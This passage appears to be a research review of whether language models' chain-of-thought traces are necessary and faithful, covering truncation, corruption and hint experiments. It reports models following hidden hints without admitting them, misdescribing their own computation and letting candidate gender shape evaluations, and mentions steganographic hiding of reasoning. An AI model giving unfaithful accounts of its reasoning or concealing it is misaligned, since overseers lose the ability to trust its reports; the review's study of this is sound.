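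Qwen3-32B was also given the problem in words. It got 62% right on four moves with its full trace, while no Qwen3 model got more than 3% without one. Without a trace, the models did equally badly on two related tasks that a fixed-depth computation can solve perfectly. Their failures therefore show that they needed a trace in practice, but not that the serial limit was the reason.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of how much serial work a model could do without writing anything down, and gives upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that its own version of the measure mostly tracks the number of layers, and that it has grown slowly in open-weight models over recent years. If that continues, long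 serial calculations will still need written steps for some time.

Models also seem to need written steps on tasks that the circuit theory treats as easy. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) give multiplication as an example in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible explanation, that a transformer can combine only a limited amount of information when it produces one token. Under that assumption, they prove that even deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a number of tokens proportional to the string's length, although a single majority gate can do it. GPT-5.2's traces grew roughly in proportion to the input on this task and two others, and tight token limits substantially lowered its performance.

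### A multiplication, step by step

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply. When the model had to answer directly, its accuracy began to fall when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and it failed completely on larger numbers. It was almost always right once it had learned to write out long multiplication before answering.

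For 3773 × 6821, the trace works out four partial products:

- 3773 × 1 = 3,773
- 3773 × 20 = 75,460
- 3773 × 800 = 3,018,400
- 3773 × 6000 = 22,638,000

It then adds the four partial products one at a time, reaching 79,233, then 3,097,633, and finally 25,735,633. Each partial product takes four digit steps, one for each digit of 3773, such as "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2". The total is 23 steps: 16 digit steps, four products and three sums. An error in almost any of them makes the final answer wrong.

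Zhu and colleagues then removed every token that was not a number or a symbol, so that the digit step above became "3*8 4 2". A model trained on these stripped traces did about as well as one trained on the full text, and sometimes better. The stripped traces still contained all 23 steps. For this task, then, the whole gain needs every step but only some of the tokens. The experiment doesn't show that one can cut the words from an existing trace, though, because the model had learned to write the short form itself.

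A second task comes closer to testing what happens when steps are missing. The model had to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, and its trace listed the best total for each square. Zhu and colleagues first replaced the digits of each total with a single vector that encoded the whole number. This lowered accuracy by nine points on 4 × 5 grids but made almost no difference on multiplication. They then merged neighbouring totals in a 5 × 5 grid, so that the model had to do up to three times as much calculation between written results. It still handled totals of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger ones dropped to nearly zero. The model could evidently skip a written result only when the arithmetic in between was easy.

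The model also uses the numbers it writes. When the researchers changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model went on to write 59,471 instead of 59,451. But this kind of test failed more often on multiplication than on the grids, mostly because the model took shortcuts. When they changed a carry in the working for 7967 × 1000, for example, the model just copied 7967 and added the zeros. Even long multiplication can therefore contain steps that the model doesn't use, possibly including the digit steps for 3773 × 1 in the example above.

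This is good evidence about how one small model does two artificial tasks, but weaker evidence for the serial-computation argument, because fixed-depth circuits can multiply, as Li and colleagues note. A larger or differently trained model might well multiply three-digit numbers without a chain of thought.

### Where a step stops affecting the answer

Outside arithmetic, it is harder to tell which steps a calculation needs. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) try to measure this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). They introduce an error into one step, delete all later steps, and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls.

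Confidence here is a margin between logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable:

NLDD = (margin with the clean trace − margin with the corrupted trace) / |margin with the clean trace| × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75%. A value above 100% means the model now scores a wrong answer above the right one, and a negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

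Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of GSM8K, PrOntoQA and Dyck-n. PrOntoQA requires chains of logical deductions about invented creatures, and Dyck-n requires predicting the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. For each task, they looked for the step where corruption has the largest average effect, which they call the reasoning horizon. The table gives the average NLDD and the position of that step.

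| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 96.7%, step 6 | 96.1%, step 5 | 61.5%, step 6 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 20.6%, step 16 | 84.3%, step 16 | −52.5%, step 11 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 3.0%, step 11 | 9.5%, step 11 | 12.5%, step 9 |

The paper places the horizon 70–85% of the way through the chain and suggests that one could prune the rest. If so, a model needs most of its trace, but not all of it. However, the results in the table range from 62.5% to 100%, and only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. Where the horizon is the last step, there is no later text in which the influence could fade. The chains are also very short. Cutting the last quarter of an eight-step chain removes two steps, which is weak evidence about a reasoning model's trace of 10,000 tokens.

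The method also makes the position hard to interpret. An error in step 2 of 8 leaves the model with two steps, while an error in step 6 leaves it with six, so NLDD mixes the effect of the error with that of the missing text. A late error may have the largest effect because the wrong number comes just before the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low value could mean either that the model barely relies on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

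Gemma's result on PrOntoQA is evidence against this view. The model was right 99% of the time, yet its margin grew by about half when the researchers corrupted a step and removed the rest. They conclude that its reasoning there is post-hoc. The later text may instead have been distracting, but in either case Gemma didn't need most of the trace. The values for Dyck-n are low for all three models. The word problems in GSM8K were the only task on which every model depended heavily on its steps.

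### Reasoning under a token limit

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (*Broken Chains*, 2026) tested much stronger models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They measured how many tokens each model normally used, then limited it to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number on AIME problems. If a few early steps produced most of the gain, half of the usual tokens should have been more than enough to achieve it.

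DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini both scored lower with limited reasoning than with none. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with its reasoning limited to half the usual length and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. At a 30% limit, it scored 7%, compared with 47% without reasoning. Gemini scored 17% with a tenth of its usual reasoning and 67% with none. As long as full reasoning beats direct answering, the share of the gain recovered is negative in all three comparisons.

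Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain leaves the model in an inconsistent state, with quantities it has introduced but not worked out, and that it then invents an ending. A simpler explanation is that the model ran out of tokens before it could answer. The paper describes no step that lets a model answer after it reaches the limit. If DeepSeek was still reasoning at that point, it gave no answer, and the problem would have been counted as wrong. The 17% could then be roughly the share of problems that DeepSeek solves in half its usual number of tokens, rather than a measure of how useful the first half of a trace is. This would also explain why GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored 0% at the 10% limit.

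The comparison with direct answering also has problems. Each condition had a token limit based on its own normal length, so "50%" allowed far fewer tokens for a direct answer than for a chain of thought. DeepSeek's direct score also changed with the limit, from 47% to 53%, though it should hardly change if the model wrote only an answer. The difference may be noise, since it would be only two problems in a set of 30, or the direct answers may have contained some reasoning.

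The token limit barely affected Grok 4.1, which scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 97% with 70% of them. Either Grok normally writes far more than necessary, or the limit didn't apply to its hidden reasoning, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

He and colleagues avoided the problem of unfinished answers by using early answering with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024. Removing the whole trace lowered the model's score by 82 points, to zero, so the share of the gain that a partial trace recovers is easy to estimate.

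| Part of the trace kept | Accuracy | Recovered share (approximate) | Traces in which the kept part already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 16% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 41% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 73% | 68.3% |

This is better evidence than *Broken Chains* that stopping a trace early removes something the model needs. Half of the trace recovers less than half of the gain, even though the model always gets to answer. The last column suggests that this is because Qwen3-32B gets a problem right mainly when the answer is already in the trace, and can rarely complete the remaining work in a single pass. Shuffling the sentences of a complete trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points across the models and tests, so a model given the complete trace probably just finds the sentence that states the answer.

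### Necessary steps and decisive steps

Those who think a few steps produce most of the gain can reasonably reply that early answering doesn't distinguish a necessary step from a difficult one. A model may need to write out a calculation that it finds easy. Bachmann and colleagues' small model improved when given only a fifth of a stronger model's trace because it could do the rest itself. The steady rise in the table is also compatible with sudden progress. If each trace reaches its answer abruptly but at a different point, the average over many traces will still rise smoothly.

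They can also accept the theorems, because these concern the shortest trace that could work, and real traces are often much longer. Tomlinson and colleagues found that frontier models use substantially more tokens than their lower bounds require. An AIME solution may need thirty dependent steps, and a 10,000-token trace could contain those steps and a lot of text the solution doesn't need.

This reply works less well for problems like the cups. Suppose a model follows each move correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of getting all hundred moves right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under continued sampling, the chance of success would climb from 37% to 100% over a correct trace, but no single move would add more than one point, and no five consecutive moves would add as many as five. Such a trace has no decisive step, even when the model is free to continue after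 every cut. Small risks that accumulate in this way may help explain why many of the correct traces that Bachmann and colleagues studied had no sharp rise.

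## The view that neither finding settles whether the reasoning is faithful

Some researchers think that whether a sentence in the trace affects the answer doesn't settle whether it is a true account of how the model got there. If nine tenths of a typical trace were shown to have no effect on the answer, they would not conclude that this part is a false account, though many people would. They would be just as unwilling to call the whole trace a true account if every sentence turned out to be essential.

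Most of the dispute is about whether text that the answer doesn't depend on must be false. The argument that it must has three premises:

1. Altering or removing most steps in a trace doesn't change the answer.
2. If altering or removing a step doesn't change the answer, the model didn't use that step to reach it.
3. If the model didn't use a step, the step misreports how the model reached the answer.

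Therefore, most of the trace misreports the model's computation.

People usually leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion about whether the text is right doesn't follow without it, because premises 1 and 2 are only about what the text does.

Researchers who think the gain needs most of the text deny premise 1, at least for hard problems. Premise 1 is also too strong for some of the larger models that Zhao and colleagues tested. But the conclusion would still be worrying with "many" in place of "most", so the critics concentrate on premises 2 and 3.

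### The case for the inference

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set three conditions that a trace must meet to be faithful:

- **Soundness:** the steps follow the standards of good reasoning for the task, such as logic, arithmetic or the law.
- **Causal relevance:** the conclusion depends on the steps.
- **Completeness:** the steps disclose all the relevant causes of the conclusion, though not every detail of the internal computation.

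They also suggest testing whether an assertion is causally relevant by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant and shouldn't have been there.

People judge each other's reasons this way too. If a manager says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, but would still have rejected him if he'd had twenty years of it, she hasn't given her real reason.

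Barez and colleagues also argue that a transformer can work out an answer in several ways at once. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise part of the 8 times table and do the division in parallel. A trace that sets out a long division then describes at most one of these routes. They also cite an internal study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation, which found that the model added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

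Some traces contradict the answers they lead to. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later it uses 13, without comment, and gets the right perimeter. The text doesn't explain the change, so the correct number must have come from somewhere else. This is better evidence of an inaccurate trace than a deletion that leaves the answer unchanged, because the text contains a claim that the model evidently didn't act on.

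Barez and colleagues worry that people rely on chains of thought where mistakes have serious consequences. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude from decorative steps that a large fraction of a trace may not be a faithful record of the computation. They found decorative steps mixed in among the steps that did affect the answer, so a reader can't skip to a reliable part. But they also say that a step with a low score may be redundant or may not reflect the model's reasoning. These faults are different, because a redundant step could accurately record something the model worked out twice.

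Part of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues build causal relevance into their definition, so a trace full of steps that don't influence the answer is unfaithful by definition, and they don't need premise 3. If faithfulness means accuracy, somebody has to show that an unused step is also a false report. Their definition also requires soundness, so a trace fails it if the model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and uses it, even though the trace accurately reports the calculation.

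### Steps that matter without changing the answer

One of the best objections to premise 2 comes from an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A trace explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted. Barez and colleagues take this to show that the model wasn't relying on the step, and they attribute the result partly to the "Hydra effect", in which blocking one route through a model causes another to take over. But if the second route takes over only when the first is blocked, the model may well have been relying on the step while it was there. Premise 2 is about what the model does when the step is present, which the deletion doesn't test.

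Paul Bogdan, the lead author of *Thought Anchors*, raised a different objection in a 2025 forum comment. A model may start with a guess and then work to confirm it. If the guess is right, the confirmation changes nothing on that problem, but Bogdan suggests it might change the answer on perhaps 1–10% of similar problems. He offers this range as an illustration and hasn't measured it.

Suppose a check catches a mistake on 5 problems out of 100. Deleting it would change 5 answers and leave 95 unchanged, so testing one problem at a time would make the check look useless on 95 of them. Yet the check raises accuracy by five points, and the model couldn't have predicted which five problems needed it. People double-check their sums for the same reason, and a record of a check that found nothing wrong can still be accurate.

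This defence works only if the model would have acted on a different result. Some of Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that it often wouldn't. In one example, they altered the numbers in the earlier working but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. In another, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer. The two traces might look equally careful to a reader, although the check affected the answer in only one.

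The model also had to answer immediately in these experiments. If it had been allowed to continue, it might have noticed the disagreement and worked out which number was right. The experiments show that some checks don't influence an immediate answer, but they don't rule out an influence on later reasoning.

Bogdan notes that reasoning models seem to have learned to write at least a few hundred tokens whatever the question, even "2 + 2 = ?". He thinks it is probably best to treat the reasoning text on such trivial questions as a by-product of training.

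### Accurate text that the answer doesn't depend on

A 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, attacks premise 3. The essay starts from the fact that nobody knows how a large model actually reaches its answers. Researchers have therefore tested an easier question, which is whether the answer depends on anything besides the text of the trace. They are checking for this causal diagram:

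question → trace → answer

If the diagram is right, the question can affect the answer only through the trace. Changing the text should then change the answer, and nothing outside the text should matter. But a trace can also be accurate under another diagram:

trace ← reasoning → answer

In this case, the model works something out internally, and the result determines both the trace and the answer. The trace can therefore describe that reasoning accurately even if changing the trace doesn't change the answer. Nostalgebraist expects this on questions that are easy for the model, where it reports what it already knows in both the trace and the answer.

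The essay illustrates this with an imaginary psychology experiment. The experimenter asks someone which language is most common in Paris, then uses a machine to control the person's voice. The person hears themselves say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. They then hear themselves begin the conclusion, "Therefore, the most common language in Paris is", but the machine switches off before the last word and they have to supply it.

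Most honest people would probably say "French", which is true, rather than "Italian", which is consistent with what they have just said but which they know is false. In the experiments that nostalgebraist criticises, a model that says "French" counts as unfaithful, because its answer doesn't follow the altered text.

The example is also a problem for the test that Barez and colleagues propose. Suppose a model's own trace includes the claim that people in France speak French, and the model answers "French". If someone reverses that claim and the model still answers "French", the test counts the original claim as irrelevant to the answer, even though it is the obvious reason for it. The model can use the same fact without taking it from the trace.

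The Paris example applies to experiments that put false statements into a trace, such as Zhao and colleagues' shifted numbers, but not to those that only delete text, because a deletion doesn't force the model to choose between truth and consistency. The example also involves a question that the model can answer directly. When a model almost never solves a competition problem without a trace, the trace can't just copy out a complete solution that the model already had. Individual steps may still be easy enough for the second diagram to apply to them, especially once the earlier text has solved most of the problem.

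Sam Bowman, who co-wrote *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drew a similar distinction in a comment on the forum post that announced the paper in July 2023. The paper found that cutting or deleting the trace made less difference to the answers of larger models. Bowman accepted that these traces were "pretty clearly post hoc in at least some sense", but he didn't think this was evidence that they were misleading, for instance by implying something false about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Each question had only one correct answer, and larger models were better at finding it, so a test that can show faithfulness only when a model makes mistakes is harder to apply to them.

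Bowman preferred tests that change the question instead. Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan and writes in its chain of thought that her income is too low. A researcher can raise the income in the application and ask again. If the model still refuses, its explanation was misleading, whether or not the model had been relying on the text. If it approves the loan, the explanation passes the test, even if deleting it would not have changed the original decision.

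In Zhao and colleagues' tests on MATH, larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, although the problems were presumably easier for them. This result doesn't fit the idea that larger models depend less on the text because they find the questions easier. The comparison is imperfect because the score measures each step separately and the models came from different developers. A model that writes fewer redundant steps could also have a smaller share of decorative ones without depending more on the trace as a whole.

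### Influential text that leaves out the cause

Whether text influences the answer doesn't settle whether it is accurate. Nostalgebraist's essay gives the extreme case of steganography, where a model hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The trace might appear to give B as the reason for answer A, while its wording encodes a different reason, C. The answer would then depend on the text even though the stated reason was wrong. Nostalgebraist expects this only if training gives the model a strong enough incentive to hide its reasoning. Barez and colleagues agree that influence isn't enough for faithfulness, because a trace can include some real causes of the answer and omit others.

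Experiments with hints provide more ordinary examples. A researcher adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question for which the model had chosen another answer. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, researchers usually call its trace unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

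Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this verdict mistakes incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A model's computation has far more parts than a few sentences can describe, so every trace leaves something out. They reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models, using hints that came from the professor, from metadata in the prompt, or from black squares that marked an option. When a model switched its answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint.

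They then gave the traces that had failed two other tests:

- **Filler tokens:** they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace counted as faithful.
- **Unlearning:** they retrained the model to forget one step at a time, then had it answer directly. If forgetting any step changed the answer, the whole trace counted as faithful.

When tested with filler tokens, more than 20% of the failed traces passed in many settings, and up to 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B when the filler tokens were black squares. When tested with unlearning, at least half of the failed traces for Llama-3.2-3B passed in every setting where the test applied. Gemma tended to do better with filler tokens and worse with unlearning, so the results of the two alternative tests also differed from each other.

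These results show that "faithful" means different things in different experiments, but not that the failed traces were accurate. Both alternative tests measure influence, which nostalgebraist argues isn't sufficient for faithfulness, and the unlearning test passes a whole trace based on a single step. The language model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions, but Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the comparison using only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

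To test whether omissions come from a lack of space, they sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. For Gemma and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces. They argue that random mentions wouldn't produce such a steady rise, but random mentions would produce the same pattern. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 89%. A person who reads only one trace would still usually see no mention of the hint.

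Their most relevant experiment asks whether a hint can act through a trace that never mentions it. It compares two effects on the probability of the hinted answer, B:

direct effect = P(B | question with hint, original trace) − P(B | question without hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(B | question without hint, hinted trace) − P(B | question without hint, original trace)

The hinted trace is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint, and it doesn't mention the hint. Suppose B has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and trace. Adding the hint above the same trace raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Using the original question with the hinted trace gives 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. The prompt in this second comparison doesn't mention the professor, so only the text of the trace can have raised the probability.

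With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely. Traces that don't mention a hint are therefore not always post-hoc, and the hint often affects the answer partly through them.

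But an indirect effect doesn't have to come from reasoning. A trace that ends with "so the answer is B" will raise the probability of B regardless of how the model arrived at it. Separating the effect of the reasoning from that of stating the answer requires looking at the earlier sentences.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, did this with a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They selected traces in which the model had followed the professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each trace under the same question with the hint removed, and let the model continue from there 100 times. In their illustration, the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with no copied text and 30% of the time after eight sentences. In the experiments, the rate generally rose as they copied more of the trace.

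This suggests that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact the model brings up or whether it reconsiders a claim. No single sentence has to be false or even strange. When the researchers asked other models to find the flaw in such traces, smaller models found none, and frontier models often accepted the reasoning even though they could easily answer the questions themselves. These were informal tests, but they suggest that careful reading won't reliably expose a cause that the trace omits.

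The same post describes a case closer to real use, in which a model assessed job applications. The candidate's gender and ethnicity affected how often the model wrote that the person was "too senior for a mid-level role", and such statements affected the final evaluation. A test of influence would correctly find that the remark mattered, but it would not show why the model made it about some candidates more often than others.

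Anthropic, by contrast, reported that unfaithful traces seldom helped the models reach their answers in its own hint experiments. The kind of hint may explain part of the difference. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a hint that reveals the answer encourages post-hoc reasoning, while a subtler one is more likely to affect the answer through the trace.

### What an unused step can tell a reader

Defenders of the inference can give up the claim that unused steps are false and still hold that a reader can't be certain from an unused step what caused the answer. The step may be an accurate transcript of internal reasoning, or a textbook solution that had nothing to do with the answer, and the words could be identical in both cases. Nostalgebraist's second diagram shows that an accurate transcript is possible, but not that any particular trace is one. The essay starts from the premise that nobody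 knows how the model reached its answer, and that premise counts against confident trust as much as against confident distrust.

Barez and colleagues therefore prefer text that demonstrably affects the answer, even if it may be incomplete. They also consider the view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with standard medical knowledge. A doctor can check whether the justification supports the diagnosis, but the justification won't help the doctor predict for which patients copying will give the wrong diagnosis.

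Nostalgebraist replies that every method of interpreting models has this problem. Researchers who study a model's internal activations find that when they disable one component, another often compensates, an effect they call self-repair. They treat this as a complication rather than a reason to abandon their methods. The comparison is a good reason to keep reading traces, but those researchers also test a component before assuming that it did what it appears to do.

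The weaker claim, that most of the trace is unconfirmed, seems right, and it is a reason to look for other evidence. It is much less alarming than the original conclusion that most of the trace is false, which would be a reason to ignore the text. Cutting or altering a trace can help show which row of the table below it belongs in, but choosing the column requires another method, such as changing the facts in the question or examining the model's internal computation.

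| | Accurate account | Inaccurate or misleading account |
|---|---|---|
| **The text influences the answer** | A small model writes out 8493 × 7 digit by digit, and changing a carry changes the product it gives. | A trace calls a candidate "too senior", which affects the evaluation, but leaves out that gender or ethnicity made the remark more likely. |
| **The text doesn't influence the answer** | A model that already knows the language of Paris writes that people in France speak French, then answers "French". | A prompt hints that the answer to a trigonometry problem is 4. The trace invents a derivation of 4, but the answer comes from the hint. |

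## Whether cutting a trace shows where its gain came from

The most direct way to find which part of a trace produces the gain is to stop the model partway and make it answer. Lanham and colleagues did this systematically in 2023 with traces of a few sentences, and researchers have since done the same with reasoning models, whose traces often run to thousands of tokens. Accuracy generally rises as a model sees more of its trace. But the studies seem to disagree widely about how much a small part contributes, largely because they measure different things.

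### Changed answers in short traces

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences per trace. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after each sentence, asked the model to answer from the part that remained, and recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after the complete trace.

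They summarized each task with one number, the area over the curve. The curve shows how often the model's answer matches its full-trace answer as it sees more of the trace, so it always ends at 100%. Suppose the match is 40% with no trace, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% after each of four sentences. If straight lines join these points, the curve's average height is 65%, so the area over it is 0.35. An area of zero would mean that the trace never changed the answer.

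| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
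| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the model seldom gave its final answer before the last two sentences. On ARC Easy, it nearly always gave it immediately. Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between the area and the gain. The correlation across the eight rows is about 0.7, but it drops to about −0.1 without AQuA.

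LogiQA shows why the link is so weak. The area counts every changed answer, whether or not it improves. Suppose a trace changes 30 answers out of 100, with 11 going from wrong to right, ten from right to wrong, and nine from one wrong option to another. Accuracy rises by only one point, but the area counts all 30 changes. Some of the changes may not even depend on the trace's content, because an unsure model can reach different answers in two complete traces.

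The test therefore can't show how much of the gain a prefix recovers, though a small area means the answer was available from the start.

In a related test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The areas were larger than with early answering on all eight tasks (0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on ARC Easy, for example), and the tasks ranked in almost the same order. Some of the difference may arise because a mistake can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

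Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often a model's answer with a complete trace differed from its answer with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from a trace, probably because they couldn't reason well enough.

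Sums allowed a cleaner comparison, because the researchers could set the difficulty by having the model add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. When the working was cut, answers changed less often in larger models and, for a given model, on easier sums. Size seems to matter mainly because it makes a given problem easier. If a model can already add two numbers directly, cutting its working will make the working look useless, but this doesn't show where the gain came from, because there was hardly any gain.

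### Long traces cut by proportion

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, studied a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, where its traces averaged about 2,400 tokens. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and told the model to give its final answer. Of the problems it had originally solved, the model still solved more than 90% when given 75% of the trace, about three quarters when given 50%, and nearly half when given 25%.

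Han and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the essential information early and that later steps contribute little. That seems too strong, because dropping the second half of the trace lost about a quarter of the correct solutions. The experiment also didn't test direct answering, so nobody can calculate from it how much of the gain a partial trace recovers. Suppose the model solves 90 problems out of 100 with the full trace and 45 with the first quarter. The first quarter recovers half of the gain if the model solves none directly, but only 10% if it solves 40 directly.

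Another drawback of starting from solved problems is that shortening the trace can't raise the score. Han and colleagues counted the unsolved problems separately and found that shorter prefixes corrected more of them, which they attribute to overthinking. Some of the later steps may well have been misleading, but almost any change to the trace will correct a few wrong answers, since they can't get worse.

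Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured direct answering in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They cut traces at every tenth of their length, using three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. At each cut, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the option letters as its next token, so it could not write any more reasoning before answering. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b scored 46.4% when answering directly and 79.4% with its full trace, and Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% and 76.6%.

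Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, contrary to what Han and colleagues concluded. The paper plots the intermediate scores but doesn't list them, so the exact share of the gain recovered isn't available here either. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A model often solves a fairly easy mathematics problem well before the end of the trace and then checks its answer, but on a science question it may still be comparing the options until the last few sentences.

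The gain in this study is also a net figure. On GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of questions went from right with direct answering to wrong with the full trace, as did 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro. A prefix can therefore recover part of the gain just by stopping before the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Long traces cut at a fixed number of tokens

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) report the most useful figures. They stopped the same five models after a fixed number of tokens on all of GPQA Diamond and 500 MMLU-Pro questions. If a trace finished before the limit, they kept the model's own answer. The shares below are calculated from their accuracy figures for three of the models.

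| Model and test | Direct accuracy | Full-trace accuracy | Share at 512 tokens | Share at 2,048 | Share at 8,192 | Traces already finished at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | 37.4% | 62.6% | 20% | 64% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 50.4% | 76.8% | 36% | 77% | 99% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 40.9% | 62.6% | 42% | 91% | 105% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 43.4% | 72.9% | 70% | 94% | 100% | 60% |
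| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 38.9% | 69.7% | 41% | 94% | 100% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 48.4% | 78.4% | 76% | 99% | 100% | 73% |

Nearly three quarters of gpt-oss-120b's traces on MMLU-Pro had already finished after 512 tokens (last column), so its 76% mostly reflects short, complete traces. That score is therefore weak evidence that a small part of a trace is enough.

Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond gives a cleaner result, because the 512-token limit cut 99% of its traces. In ordinary runs its median trace was about 4,500 tokens, so the limit kept roughly the first ninth of a typical trace, which recovered a fifth of the gain. That is more than its proportional share, but far from most of the gain. The estimate is rough because it depends on an increase of five points, or about ten questions.

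On MMLU-Pro, a limit of 512 tokens, about half of Qwen3-14B's median trace, recovered 36% of the gain. He and colleagues found a similar result on AIME, where half of the trace recovered about 41%. But the 36% includes gains from any traces that finished within the limit. About 19% of traces did, and 92% of their answers were right. If the model could have answered those questions just as well directly, the whole increase came from the traces that were cut, which recovered 36% of their own gain. If those questions were as hard to answer directly as the average question, the cut traces recovered about 9%. The true figure is probably between the two.

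### Whether the model can use what it has written

A prefix may score low because the model is bad at answering when interrupted, even if the prefix contains much of value.

A cut trace can look strange. On a question about the densities of planets, Ballon and colleagues kept the first tenth of a Qwen3-4B trace, which ended mid-sentence. They then added a standard line saying time was limited and the model had to answer now. The wording doesn't seem to matter much, because just closing the reasoning gave comparable results. Qwen's developer recommends limiting reasoning this way, so the Qwen3 models may handle it better than most.

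Ballon and colleagues then replaced each trace with other text of the same length. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5% when answering directly and 74.6% with its own full trace. Random tokens gave 41.5%, so extra length didn't help, as Lanham and colleagues had found with filler tokens. A trace written for a different question gave 24.1%, so sensible but irrelevant text was evidently much more harmful than random tokens. An experiment that replaces steps with plausible but wrong ones can therefore make the original steps look more necessary than they were.

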